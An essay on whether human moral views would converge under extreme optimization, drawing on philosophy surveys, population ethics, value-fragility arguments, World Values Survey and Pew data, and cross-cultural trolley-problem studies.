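| Abortion in the first trimester | 82% permissible | 13% impermissible | 76% |
| Entering the experience machine | 77% would not | 13% would | 75% |
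| Diverting a trolley from five people towards one | 63% switch | 13% don't switch | 71% |
| Capital punishment | 75% impermissible | 18% permissible | 69% |
| Pushing a man off a bridge to save five | 56% don't push | 22% push | 60% |
| Choosing immortality | 45% would | 41% would not | 50% |
| Eating meat | 48% permissible | 45% impermissible | 50% |

These figures provide little evidence that agreement falls as cases get stranger. Philosophers agree about the experience machine almost as much as about abortion, and they split evenly over immortality and over eating meat. They also agree on abortion without agreeing on a moral theory: 37% accept or lean towards virtue ethics, 32% deontology and 31% consequentialism, with some choosing more than one.

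The comparison is still a weak test. Nobody chose the questions to match, and only 23% of the 7,685 philosophers invited completed the survey, most of them at universities in English-speaking countries. More importantly, the machine and immortality questions concern the respondent's own life. A philosopher who would never plug in would give the same answer whether she was content to let others do so or regarded a galaxy full of occupied tanks as a catastrophe.

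### The repugnant conclusion

The survey had no question about Parfit's own test, which compares populations of different sizes. The repugnant conclusion, as Parfit named it, is that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger imaginable population would be better, other things being equal, even though its members have lives barely worth living. Anyone who ranks populations by total well-being must accept this. If the ten billion score 100 each, their total is a trillion, and slightly more than a trillion people scoring 1 each would have a higher total. Someone who ranks populations by average well-being prefers the ten billion, whose average is 100 rather than 1. When the number of people is fixed, the two rankings are always the same, because the average is the total divided by a constant.

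Few people like the conclusion, but it is hard to reject because a series of harmless-looking steps leads to it. The argument starts with ten billion people at a welfare level of 100. The first step adds another ten billion at 50, on a distant planet, without affecting the original group. The new people are glad to be alive and nobody is worse off, so this doesn't seem to make things worse. The second step puts all twenty billion at 80. This raises both total and average welfare and removes the inequality, which looks like an improvement. Twenty billion people at 80 therefore seem better than ten billion at 100. Repeating the two steps enough times leads to an enormous population with lives barely worth living. Parfit called the core of this argument the mere addition paradox. To avoid the conclusion, one has to reject a step that seems fine on its own or deny that a series of improvements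 must lead to a better outcome.

In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh et al., 2021), 29 researchers agreed that a theory is not inadequate merely because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. They also agreed that the support many plausible principles give the conclusion is no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent, and that a theory's other properties may prove decisive. They took no position on whether the conclusion is true or whether avoiding it counts in a theory's favour.

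Their reasons differed, and some rejected arguments that others endorsed. Some distrust the intuition that the conclusion is repugnant, because nobody can picture a trillion lives, readers may imagine themselves among the population, and the phrase "barely worth living" can call to mind a life that is actually bad. Others think the conclusion is simply correct, as Torbjörn Tännsjö, one of the 29, has argued for two decades. Still others doubt that "a life worth living" means anything definite outside a particular context, in which case the conclusion may be ill-defined. Parfit eventually decided it had been a mistake to reject strong arguments just because their conclusions seemed implausible.

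This resembles the agreement about endangered species that Sunstein described, in which people support the same result for different reasons. But the result here is a rule for judging theories, which leaves open which world to build. If two signatories were each given a galaxy, one could fill it with a few superb lives and the other with countless modest ones. The number of signatures also doesn't show how common the position is among specialists, since people signed because they agreed.

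The statement argues in part that theories which imply the repugnant conclusion may agree with theories which avoid it in every decision anyone could actually face. That may well be true of present governments, but stronger optimization makes more decisions possible. *No Easy Eutopia* points out that a total utilitarian with fixed resources might do best by creating vast numbers of beings with comparatively low well-being, and would then regard a small population of excellent lives as missing almost all the value. Someone who thinks that a new life improves the world only if it is well above barely worth living could rank the small population higher.

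### Why present agreement may not last

Thought experiments can show that moral theories diverge in extreme cases, but they don't show that people will. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* that today's moral agreement is a poor guide to the future, partly because so much of it concerns things that are useful for many different goals, like health and wealth. Their example is hedonists and preference theorists, who think that well-being consists in getting what one wants. Both want to cure disease, since sick people feel worse and can do less of what they want. Once everyone is healthy, the hedonists' further improvements may turn a life into undifferentiated bliss with fewer and fewer preferences. Preference theorists would think that this life stops getting better at some point and may start getting worse.

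People who hold an objective list theory of well-being, which counts things like autonomy and growth as good in themselves, might think that a future of "happiness machines", blissful but without autonomy or growth, had lost almost everything of value. A strict hedonist would think that a civilization of scholars, artists and friends was using resources that could have powered happiness machines instead.

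People also have reasons to conform, because anyone who voices or acts on very unusual moral views risks disapproval and finds it harder to trade and cooperate. Stated agreement may therefore exceed real agreement. The pressure can also change what people believe. In 1890, after the US government pressed the Mormon Church hard to end polygamy, the Church's president reported a divine revelation against it. Most Mormons today disapprove of polygamy. The example supports the claim that pressure creates agreement, but also shows the agreement can outlast the pressure. So it isn't clear how much agreement would disappear if people no longer needed one another's approval.

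The next argument is that people have hardly begun to reflect, so their present agreement is weak evidence that they would still agree after much more reflection. Two walkers who leave the same spot in slightly different directions are still close after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. Technology could extend reflection, because people might alter their own minds or take advice from AI systems with different training. The analogy assumes, however, that nothing draws the walkers together. If reflection leads people toward the same conclusions, their views could converge, as travellers from different villages get closer when they all head for the sea.

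People can agree on many improvements to the world and still disagree about the best future. If two people listed improvements in order of priority, beginning with ending curable diseases and extreme poverty, their lists might match for a very long way, perhaps far beyond anything present politics could achieve, before reaching a point where one person's best future rules out the other's. MacAskill and Moorhouse believe that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best, so they think each person would lose most of the achievable value from this conflict.

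Their toy model for that belief scores a future as the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so a single bad factor is enough to ruin an otherwise excellent future. With five factors, the average future scores about 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of all futures scores only 0.034, and one better than 999 in 1,000 scores about 0.48. As with comfort, friendship and freedom, though, the low scores come mostly from the multiplication. If the model averaged the five factors, a typical future would score 0.5.

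#### Reflection with and without moral facts

Whether or not there are moral facts to discover, MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that people would agree again if they reflected long enough, with better information and no mistakes in reasoning.

If there are no objective moral facts, as 26% of the philosophers in the PhilPapers survey believe or lean towards believing, then ethics has many "free parameters", settings that neither logic nor evidence fixes. Even if two people became classical utilitarians, they would still have to agree on what pleasure is and which experiences are best, out of a vast range that includes many nobody has ever had. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare their chance of agreeing to that of two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack. People with more complicated values would also have to agree on which other goods count and exactly how to trade one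 against another.

Their list includes the question of which brains or other physical structures produce pleasure most efficiently, but that item isn't really free. The difficulty is in choosing which experience to produce, and once two people agree on that, engineers could settle the question of efficiency.

People who reflect on their values also have to decide how much weight to give their first intuitions relative to a theory's simplicity, whether to remove every inconsistency, and how far from their present values they are willing to go. Two people with identical intuitions could reach different conclusions if they made these choices differently.

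Of the philosophers surveyed, 62% support moral realism, the view that there are moral facts. If it is true, careful thinkers have something to converge on, and MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this makes convergence likelier. But the correct moral view might strike most people as alien, and learning it might not motivate them. Philosophers are split 41% to 39% on whether moral beliefs motivate by their nature. If moral beliefs do, people may prefer not to learn facts that would make them act against their own interests, much as they dislike being lectured about how much they should give to charity. If moral beliefs don't, people may learn the facts and carry on as before, like those who are sure they ought to give to charity but never do.

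Many people may not want to act on the conclusions they would reach after long reflection. Someone buying a birthday present for their partner might suspect that after countless years of ethical thought they would see no special reason to favour their partner over a stranger, but they would probably still buy the present. This reluctance would preserve much of ordinary morality, along with ordinary disagreements that reflection might have removed.

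### Bounded and linear values

How much a remaining disagreement matters depends partly on how people's values respond to scale. With linear values, each further unit of well-used resources adds as much value as the last. Bounded values have a ceiling, and a person may get close to it with limited resources. *No Easy Eutopia* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any time, all free and wonderfully happy, on a restored Earth or beyond it if they choose. Someone with bounded values might consider this nearly as good as a future could be, while someone with linear values would consider it close to nothing compared with what was possible. About twenty billion galaxies are within reach, so by the linear measure even an ideal civilization that filled the Milky Way would achieve only a twenty-billionth of the possible value.

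Linear values also lead to strange gambles. Suppose the choice is between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise. If a near-best future makes ideal use of all twenty billion galaxies, the gamble is worth 200,000 perfect Milky Ways on average, so a person with linear values should take it. Cowen's dilemma arises again here, since linear values let quantity outweigh everything else, while bounded values prevent this by giving further quantity almost no weight.

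How much one party loses when the other's values are optimized depends heavily on whether those values are bounded or linear. Carlsmith mentions two goals that look similar, making at least one paperclip and making as many as possible. An agent that pursues the second goal also completely satisfies the first, but an agent that pursues the first might make only one paperclip when it could have filled a universe with them. Similarly, a person with bounded values may be perfectly happy in a corner of a world built by someone with linear values, and the two might strike a bargain, whereas two people with different linear values want the same galaxies for different purposes.

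MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that bounded values are harder to satisfy than they look. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, and distant civilizations have already created enormous value, then humanity's contribution is too small for the limit to matter, and the values are linear in practice. If the limit applies only to the difference humanity makes, much depends on how a person combines good and bad. Suppose she scores them separately, each on its own curve, and a single solar system's worth is enough to take either score halfway to its limit. In a civilization spread over 10²² stars, if one part in 10²² is bad, the bad adds up to a solar system's worth. The score for the good is already at its limit and can't rise to make up for this, so the future ends up below half of the best possible score.

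Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the ceiling would avoid this. MacAskill and Moorhouse find that method less natural, because one small utopia could then change a future containing a million galaxies of misery from worthless to excellent. They are probably right that it is odd, but hardly anyone has a settled view about how to add up misery on that scale, so the argument is better evidence about the available theories than about what people value.

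### Fragile values

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, gave the best-known argument that small differences in values could be ruinous. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he claimed that a future would contain almost nothing of worth unless it was shaped by goals inherited in detail from human morals. He imagined a mind with every human value except a dislike of boredom, which would replay one perfect experience forever. A second mind wanted the feelings of discovery and love but didn't care whether it discovered or loved anything. A third valued everything humans do except conscious experience, so it made real discoveries that nobody consciously enjoyed. Yudkowsky thought that more than one kind of omission could by itself destroy all value, though he didn't think every omission would.

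Carlsmith credits the writer Katja Grace with noticing that these are special kinds of small difference. Each removes an ingredient completely, as A did with freedom in the nine-unit example, where B lost much less from a moderately lower weight. Yudkowsky's three minds don't support his broader claim that value falls rapidly as soon as one begins to alter an exact specification of worthwhile happiness.

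Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* asks why Yudkowsky's argument for worrying about machines, if it works, would not apply to other people too. The most formal version of the argument Carlsmith knew of is a strong form of Goodhart's law, which applies to people as well as machines. In this version, extreme optimization searches so widely that the outcome ranked highest by one set of values is no better than a random outcome by the other.

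This happened to B when the differences had heavy tails, but not when the scores were normal. The argument assumes that the correlation between the scales breaks down, and Carlsmith acknowledged that it needs a much fuller account of when and why this happens.

He found human examples that make the worry less abstract. Some of his friends would accept a future of experience machines, or of one optimal experience repeated forever. By Yudkowsky's standard, these people would destroy all value if they got their way. If the PhilPapers figures are a guide, about one philosopher in eight would at least enter the machine. Classical utilitarians might split into factions with slightly different recipes for perfect pleasure, and each faction could regard the others' universes as wasted. Selfishness divides people even more simply, because Bob wants good things for Bob and Sally wants them for Sally.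 Two perfectly similar egoists can therefore have completely opposed aims.

Carlsmith also describes where this reasoning leads, though he does not endorse it. A person who believed that any difference in values was fatal couldn't trust anyone else with the future, or even her later self, who might have read a book or fallen in love and come out slightly changed. Only her present self would be fit to rule. It seems reasonable to treat this conclusion as a sign that the premise is too strong, since people change over their lives without coming to see their earlier hopes as worthless.

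In a later essay he separated two claims that are easy to confuse. The first, value fragility, is that if two agents have slightly different values on reflection, a future optimized intensely for one agent's values will be poor by the other's standards. The second, non-convergent reflection, is that agents who start with slightly different desires and convictions will end up with somewhat different values after reflecting. Either claim could be true without the other. A wide range of people might arrive at the same values on reflection, even though a tiny departure from those values would be disastrous. Or people might arrive at slightly different values and still like the worlds optimized for one another's values.

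A person should expect to dislike a neighbour's ideal future only if both claims hold. The walkers and the free parameters are arguments for non-convergent reflection. The contrast between bliss and satisfied preferences is a weaker argument for fragility than it seems, because those two theories of well-being already differ substantially.

### Reasons to expect less divergence

Carlsmith's guesses are fairly optimistic. He expects that small variations on a single person would often reach the same values on reflection. When he hazily imagines the ideal futures of various other people, he wouldn't be surprised to find them pretty great by his own standards, though he presents this as a hunch. MacAskill used to think that the future, if humanity survives, would achieve less than 1% of its potential value on average. After working through arguments about convergence and bargaining, he raised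 the figure to between 5% and 10%. This sounds gloomier than Carlsmith's view, but the two may not be far apart, because a future could fall 90% short of the best possible one and still be pretty great.

Values focused on avoiding suffering are an exception to fragility. People with these values would not much mind a universe of paperclips, staples or bare rock, because none of these can suffer, and most outcomes an optimizer might aim for contain little suffering. But an empty universe that may suit someone who cares only about preventing pain would deprive almost everyone else of everything they wanted. Such a person may also have more to fear from other humans than from a paperclip maximizer. For example, if Guzey is right about what makes a life meaningful, a world designed for meaning will contain a good deal of adversity.

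Fragility also weakens if people's values include some concern for whether others get what they want. How much this helps depends on whether values are bounded or linear. Suppose that A controls twenty billion galaxies and B would be content with one. Even a very slight concern for B is enough to make A give up that galaxy, since A would lose almost nothing. If B's values are linear instead, and A values a galaxy used for B's purposes a tenth as much as one used for A's own, A will keep them all, because each galaxy is worth more to A when used for A's purposes. A rule of leaving other people a fair share would protect B better than slight sympathy, if A still accepted the rule after long reflection.

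Another reason for optimism is that human minds are much alike. People share most of their genes and the basic design of their brains, and they learn their values from one another. Carlsmith accepts that two humans start out closer than a human and a machine do, but he asks how close they need to be. According to Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a core argument of a recent book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares is that knowing how natural selection or training shaped a mind reveals little about what it will want in other settings. Human minds evolved for life in small bands, and natural selection never acted on what people would do with a galaxy.

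MacAskill and Moorhouse go further and think it unlikely that humans would converge on a moral view without aliens and machines converging on it too. If nearly all the value lies in a very narrow range of futures, shared human preferences are too vague to guide everyone there. Something independent of those preferences would have to do so, such as unusually strong arguments for the correct view, and it would probably work on aliens and machines as well. This reasoning is sound if the range really is that narrow. People who would be satisfied with a broad range of good futures don't need to agree as precisely, and for them a shared dislike of pain and loneliness might be enough.

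History gives reason to doubt that moral agreement breaks down whenever circumstances become strange. Modern life is already very far from the conditions in which humans evolved, yet people from many societies have come to condemn slavery, and surveys such as the World Values Survey suggest that values shift in similar directions as countries grow richer.

MacAskill and Moorhouse offer several other explanations for this convergence. Liberal values may have spread because of who happened to industrialize first and win the major wars. They may suit economies that depend on educated workers, in which case they could fade once human labour has no economic value. Or globalization may have rewarded countries for conforming. Each explanation describes a cause that might not last, though none of them shows that convergence will end.

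Whether a change counts as progress also depends on whose standard is used. A total utilitarian could regard the shift to smaller families as an enormous loss, since the United States would have over a billion people if its fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman. Many past improvements happened because the victims of discrimination and cruelty could protest, strike and persuade. Chickens can't do any of this, and people may one day design digital minds that never complain about serving them. The people who would have existed if an earlier generation had chosen a larger population can't object either.

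## Surveys of everyday norms and national values

The largest body of evidence on how far people agree about ordinary cases comes from the World Values Survey. Since 1981 its interviewers have asked people around the world many of the same questions, in rounds called waves that each take several years. Every wave draws a fresh sample of adults in each country, so the survey can track changes in a country but not in individuals. The latest complete wave, Wave 7, ran from 2017 to 2022. Together with its European sister project, the European Values Study, it reached more than 156,000 people in 92 countries and regions. Wave 8 began in January 2024 and was due to run until 2026, according to *World Values Survey*, a summary by the Center for Political Studies at the University of Michigan.

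In the moral questions, respondents rate whether an act can be justified, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The wave 6 list, which UC San Diego reproduces, has fourteen acts, including stealing property, taking a bribe, dodging a fare, divorce, abortion, homosexuality, euthanasia and a man beating his wife.

### Where countries agree and where they split

Few people anywhere defend stealing or cheating, and opinion about such acts changes little. King's College London's *A growing liberalisation* (2023), which counts scores of 8 to 10 as "justifiable", found that 2% of Britons considered fare-dodging justifiable in 1981, a figure that had barely changed by 2022. The share who would justify cheating on taxes fell from 7% to 1%. Agreement is not complete even about stealing. In the World Values Survey (2023) data for Iraq, the 1,200 answers about stealing property range from 1 to 10.

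Countries differ much more over sex, marriage and the ending of life. The table uses King's College London's figures to show the share of people in each of seven countries who called each act justifiable. The average weights equally all 24 countries in the King's comparison (23 for homosexuality). The last row gives the pair agreement for two people drawn at random from that pool, counting only whether each calls the act justifiable.

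| | Homosexuality | Divorce | Euthanasia | Abortion | Suicide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 81% | 79% | 46% | 74% | 16% |
| United Kingdom | 65% | 63% | 47% | 47% | 18% |
| United States | 44% | 38% | 30% | 24% | 9% |
| Japan | 44% | 42% | 37% | 17% | 5% |
| Brazil | 26% | 41% | 14% | 7% | 5% |
| China | 7% | 14% | 20% | 5% | 3% |
| Nigeria | 2% | 5% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Average of all countries | 34% | 38% | 26% | 24% | 8% |
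| Pair agreement | 55% | 53% | 61% | 64% | 85% |

Two people from this pool usually agree about suicide, but on divorce and homosexuality they agree little more often than people in an evenly split population would. These figures are crude because they group answers of 7 with answers of 1. The countries also can't be ranked on a single scale from strict to permissive. Chinese respondents were almost three times as likely to accept euthanasia as homosexuality, while Swedes were far more likely to accept homosexuality.

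National averages don't show whether people disagree with their neighbours or with foreigners. In 2025, the Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries whether each of nine behaviours was morally unacceptable, morally acceptable or not a moral issue. *In 25-Country Survey, Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (Evans, Lesage and colleagues 2026) reports that 5% of Germans and 96% of Nigerians called homosexuality unacceptable. If all other answers are grouped together, two randomly chosen Germans would agree on this question more than 90% of the time, as would two Nigerians, but a German and a Nigerian would agree only 9% of the time.

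Extramarital affairs, by contrast, drew the strongest disapproval of the nine behaviours, and at least half the adults in every country called them unacceptable. But in France only 53% did, so two French adults chosen at random would agree about affairs only about half the time. Whether people agree that affairs are wrong therefore depends on whether agreement is measured between countries or between individuals.

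Ronald Inglehart, who founded the World Values Survey, and the political scientist Christian Welzel summarized how values differ between countries on two dimensions. One runs from traditional values, which stress religion, family ties and respect for authority, to secular-rational values, which stress them less. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which stress tolerance, personal freedom and a say in public life. A country can score high on one dimension and low on the other. Russia is secular but emphasizes survival values, whereas most of Latin America is traditional but scores high on self-expression.

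### Whether national values are converging

Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions are part of modernization theory, a theory of how values change. In this theory, industrialization moves a society towards secular-rational values, and the later growth of a knowledge economy moves it towards self-expression. If all countries follow this path, their present differences mostly reflect how far each has gone, and they should become more alike as poorer countries catch up.

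In 2024 Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev reported that national values had diverged. They took 40 questions that the World Values Survey had asked in all seven waves, with answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They rescaled the answers to each question to run from 0 to 1, averaged them within each country, and measured the spread of the national averages in each wave. The spread grew for 27 of the 40 questions. Between the first wave and the last it rose by 141% for homosexuality, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for the importance of obedience in children.

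When their countries were first surveyed, for example, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality for a child to learn. By the most recent surveys, the figure had fallen to 18% in Australia and risen to 49% in Pakistan. Australians also became much more accepting of divorce, while Pakistani attitudes toward it hardly changed.

New countries joined the survey over the years, which could have widened the spread even if nobody had changed their mind. Jackson and Medvedev therefore repeated the analysis on 33 countries with data from the 1990s, the 2000s and the 2010s. These countries also moved apart between the 1990s and the 2000s, but their spread did not change significantly in the next decade. The average movement was also small. Across all 40 questions, a country's typical distance from the world median grew by about 0.003 per wave on the 0-to-1 scale.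 The large increases were concentrated in questions about personal freedom and obedience, where rich Western countries moved away from the rest.

Countries were closer together in the early 1980s partly because acceptance was low even in places that are now very liberal. Only 12% of Britons called homosexuality justifiable in 1981, compared with 66% in 2022. So part of the earlier agreement was shared disapproval, and forty years of ordinary social change were enough to end it, without anyone pushing a value to its limit.

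The divergence may be temporary. If some countries change early and others follow, the spread will first grow and then shrink, probably with a plateau in between. Evans and colleagues found a few signs that latecomers are changing. The share of Kenyans who call divorce morally wrong fell from 59% in 2013 to 30% in 2025, and disapproval declined in half of the 22 countries that Pew surveyed in both years. In India, however, disapproval rose from 53% to 65%.

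Wealth alone doesn't seem to lead every country to the same values. Income per person in both Canada and Hong Kong doubled from about $25,000 in 2000 to about $50,000 in 2020. On Jackson and Medvedev's scale, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them widened by half. Rich countries tend to hold values similar to those of other rich countries. But neighbouring countries have also grown more alike over the decades, and countries with similar religions hold similar values even after allowing for wealth and location.

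#### Why past convergence might not continue

Values have converged over a longer period. Almost no government now defends slavery, and most dictatorships at least pretend to be democracies, which would have seemed bizarre two centuries ago. The survey data are relevant to the three causes of this convergence that MacAskill and Moorhouse suggested in their essay for Forethought: chance in which countries industrialized first and won the major wars, the needs of modern economies, and pressure to conform.

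Neighbouring countries' values are becoming more alike, which suggests that a region's history continues to shape its values after its income has caught up. This fits fairly well with the view that shared values are a historical accident. If they are, there is no reason to expect the next big change to push values in the same direction as the last.

Canada and Hong Kong had similar growth but different amounts of change, which counts against a simple economic explanation. Prosperity could still loosen old rules everywhere, but by different amounts.

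Stronger powers have sometimes imposed their standards on others. Britain pressed many countries to abolish the slave trade, and Germany and Japan embraced democratic values after losing a war. Such pressure would explain why governments' official principles look more alike than their citizens' survey answers. The agreement between governments would then also depend on countries continuing to need or fear one another, and a country with overwhelming technology might do neither.

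Even so, slavery is still condemned long after Britain lost the power to enforce its abolition. But past convergence alone is not enough reason to expect moral views to keep converging, particularly since the best data on the past forty years show little sign of it.

### Everyday conduct

Surveys about abortion and divorce may exaggerate disagreement, because researchers choose such questions partly for being controversial. Most choices in daily life are more mundane. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) covers fifteen kinds of behaviour, such as arguing, flirting, singing and eating, in ten settings, such as a funeral, a library, a bus and a job interview. More than 25,000 people in 90 societies used a six-point scale to rate how appropriate various combinations of behaviour and setting were.

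The 150 combinations ranked in much the same order everywhere, and ratings varied far more between situations than between societies. People also agreed on what is wrong with each behaviour. In both Ethiopia and Sweden, for example, people considered kissing in a job interview vulgar and laughing out loud in a library inconsiderate. The researchers asked what would bother someone who disapproved of a behaviour, then compared societies that prioritize protecting individuals with those that prioritize loyalty, authority and purity. The two groups' answers correlated at 0.96 for vulgarity and 0.92 for lack of consideration.

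These norms are also stable. Eriksson and colleagues could compare their main results for 22 societies with those of a study from 2000 to 2003, and the two sets of ratings looked very similar. The small changes were mostly in the same direction across societies. Crying became more acceptable in all 22, while flirting and arguing became less acceptable in more than four-fifths of them. National averages on sexual morality, by contrast, differed widely during those years.

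The samples were not representative. More than half the participants were students, the average age was 27, and people who answer online questionnaires may be more alike across countries than their compatriots are. To check for this, the researchers compared participants' views on religion and on issues like abortion with those in representative surveys, and the national scores correlated at 0.81 and 0.72. These correlations are reassuring about differences between countries, but they don't rule out that students everywhere are a little more alike than their parents are.

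Anthropological records point to broader agreement. In 2019 Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues published a search of ethnographies from 60 societies for moral judgements about seven forms of cooperation: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting property. In 961 of the 962 judgements they found, people regarded the cooperative behaviour as good. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people could admire open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of anyone.

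A score of 961 out of 962 is nearly unanimous, but the question was easy, because hardly any society could last long if it despised both bravery and the return of favours. The result doesn't measure what people think when two of the seven behaviours conflict, for example when a judge can help a brother only by dividing goods unfairly.

### Approval and priorities

Eriksson and colleagues asked nine questions that set one kind of wrong against another. For example, they asked what is right when someone must either cause a person pain or be disloyal to their kin. Countries' scores on the nine questions varied widely, from −1.9 in Ethiopia, where people leaned most towards loyalty, authority and purity, to 1.3 in Sweden, where they leaned most towards protecting individuals. A country's score correlated at 0.90 with its acceptance of homosexuality, abortion and divorce.

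Yet the same score made only a modest difference to everyday norms. Appropriateness ratings were about 0.28 higher for each additional point, so the gap between Ethiopia and Sweden is roughly 0.9 on the six-point scale. Swedes are more permissive overall, but they rank the 150 combinations in nearly the same order as everyone else. This closely resembles Alexander's story about Mr. Red and Ms. Green. People recognize the same considerations but weigh them differently, which hardly matters on a bus or in a library but becomes obvious when a question makes them choose between those considerations. The comparison between countries is somewhat uncertain because some of the nine questions did not work in quite the same way everywhere.

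In most wrongdoing, a bad intention and a bad result go together. Someone who walks off with another person's bag, for example, usually meant to take it. In a 2016 study, H. Clark Barrett and colleagues separated the two by telling people in ten societies about acts such as theft or poisoning a water supply, and varying whether the act was deliberate or accidental. Eight of the societies lived by foraging, herding or small-scale farming, and two were Western. All ten took intentions and excuses into account, but to very different degrees. People in Los Angeles blamed accidents much less than deliberate acts, while on the Fijian island of Yasawa the difference was slight.

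Both studies used everyday cases, disloyalty to kin and honest mistakes, so moral agreement can fail in ordinary life whenever two things that usually go together separate. Optimization would make such separations more common, which gives some support to Alexander's worry. But a difference in weights need not be disastrous. In the earlier example with 100 units to spend on happiness, Green lost only a third of the available value to Red. We can't tell from these surveys how much an Ethiopian would lose in a world optimized for Swedish values.

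The "justifiable" questions are especially bad at measuring weights because the scale has a floor. A person who would steal bread to save a life might answer 2. But a person who wouldn't steal to save one life has to answer 1, as does a person who wouldn't steal to save a billion, although the two would want very different things from a powerful agent. The survey's question about children has a similar limit because it only asks respondents to pick up to five important qualities from a list. Two countries might choose obedience and independence equally often but differ in how much independence they would give up for slightly more obedience. If parents could one day design a child's character, that difference would matter, and people who picked the same five qualities might raise very different children.

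A recent study comes somewhat closer to measuring people's priorities. *Does a forest matter more than a foreigner?* (Dolan, 2026) reports that university students in 41 cultural groups sorted 30 people, animals and things into four rings according to how much moral concern they deserved. In nearly every group, family and friends came first and murderers were near the bottom. The groups differed most over whether distant people matter more than nature. Only 21 of the 41 placed foreign citizens and political opponents above coral reefs and old-growth forests.

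Today this disagreement is mostly over modest sums, such as a government's budgets for foreign aid and conservation, and most governments fund both. If people could arrange a whole galaxy, someone who cares more about distant people might settle every habitable planet, while someone who cares more about forests might leave most of them wild. The rings show only which of the two values comes first, so nobody knows how many planets either person would give up.

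## Trolley cases and the Moral Machine

Trolley problems come closer than opinion surveys to showing how people trade one value against another, because they force a choice between saving lives and not killing, which nearly everyone values. In a trolley problem, someone can save five people only by doing something that kills one.

Researchers mostly use three versions of the trolley case. In Switch, a runaway railway car is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Loop, the side track curves back towards the five, so diverting the car saves them only because it hits the person on the loop and stops. In Footbridge, the bystander is on a bridge next to a large man, and the only way to stop the car is to push him in front of it.

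The death in Switch is a side effect, since the five would be just as safe if the side track were empty. In Footbridge the man's body is the means of saving them, and the bystander must use physical force against him. Loop requires no such force, but many people find it hard to say whether the bystander intends the death or merely foresees it.

### The same order in 42 countries

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analysed 70,000 people's answers to all three cases. The answers came from the Moral Machine, a popular website about the ethics of self-driving cars. Between June 2017 and March 2019, visitors who chose its "Classic" mode saw the cases in random order, with drawings, and said what the bystander should do. The analysis covers every country where at least 200 people answered all three.

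People in all 42 countries were most willing to sacrifice one person in Switch, less willing in Loop and least willing in Footbridge. Earlier evidence on Loop had been weaker. In Many Labs 2, which had data from 19 countries, participants in two countries tended to be more willing to sacrifice one person in Loop than in Switch, though typically only about 39 people answered each case.

The table gives the share of people who chose the sacrifice, averaged across countries. The last column converts this share to pair agreement for two people drawn from a pool that weights the countries equally.

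| Case | Chose the sacrifice | Pair agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 81% | 69% |
| Loop | 72% | 60% |
| Footbridge | 51% | 50% |

The countries all rank the three cases in the same order, but two people chosen at random agree about Footbridge only about half the time. If everyone who would push the man would also act in Loop and Switch, and everyone who would act in Loop would also act in Switch, then 51% of people act in all three cases, 21% act in everything except Footbridge, 9% act only in Switch and 19% never act. Although nobody in this population disputes the order, two people drawn at random from it give the same three answers only 35% of the time.

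Awad and colleagues used funnel plots to separate real differences between countries from chance. Each point is a country, plotted by its number of respondents and the gap between its answers to two cases. Chance affects small samples more, so countries with few respondents scatter widely. If the true gap is the same everywhere, the points draw closer together as samples grow, forming a funnel. The gap between Switch and Loop followed this pattern. The gap between Loop and Footbridge was about twice as large on average and varied more among countries with large samples than among those with small ones.

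That variation is unlikely to be due to chance, and Awad and colleagues concluded that culture strongly influences answers to Footbridge. But the mix of visitors may also have differed from country to country, and a larger sample reduces random error without making volunteers more representative of their countries.

#### Why some countries accept the sacrifice more

Willingness to sacrifice varied a good deal between countries in all three cases. Americans were much more willing than people in China or Japan, but this comparison exaggerates the difference between East and West, because willingness in the United States is among the highest in the West and willingness in China and Japan is among the lowest in Asia.

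Awad and colleagues were particularly interested in relational mobility, which is how easily people in a society can form new relationships and leave old ones. Across the 23 countries with data, its correlation with willingness to sacrifice was 0.67 for Switch, 0.56 for Loop and 0.64 for Footbridge. The relationship held after they allowed for individualism, income and religiosity. Among Asian countries alone, the correlations were 0.95, 0.83 and 0.93. These estimates are imprecise because they rest on very few countries. The true correlation for Loop could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.98.

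The proposed explanation is that people who endorse the sacrifice seem less trustworthy to others. Making that impression is riskier where friends are hard to replace, and people there may come to find endorsing the sacrifice unthinkable. If this is right, some of the difference between countries comes from people's need for one another's approval, which a very powerful agent would not share. But the earlier evidence that endorsing the sacrifice damages a person's reputation came only from Western societies.

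Jiang and Harvey (2025), in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, asked English and Chinese participants how likely they would be to act and how many people out of 100 would find the act acceptable. Both groups were more willing to flip the switch than to push the man, but the Chinese participants were less willing than the English to flip it. Participants in both groups thought others would accept the sacrifice more readily than they would carry it out themselves, and this gap was larger in the Chinese sample. Jiang and Harvey took the larger gap as a sign that other people's opinions mattered more to the Chinese participants. It could also mean that people expect others to accept an act but do not want to do it themselves.

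#### Who answered, and how firmly

The Moral Machine's visitors were volunteers. Of the roughly 20,000 who described themselves in an optional survey, 75% were men, 75% were younger than 32 and 73% had been to college. They were also more secular and left-wing than the general population. These differences may help explain why half of them would push the man, compared with 22% of the philosophers in the PhilPapers survey. Awad and colleagues also noted that acceptance of such sacrifices has risen over the past few decades, particularly among people born after 1990.

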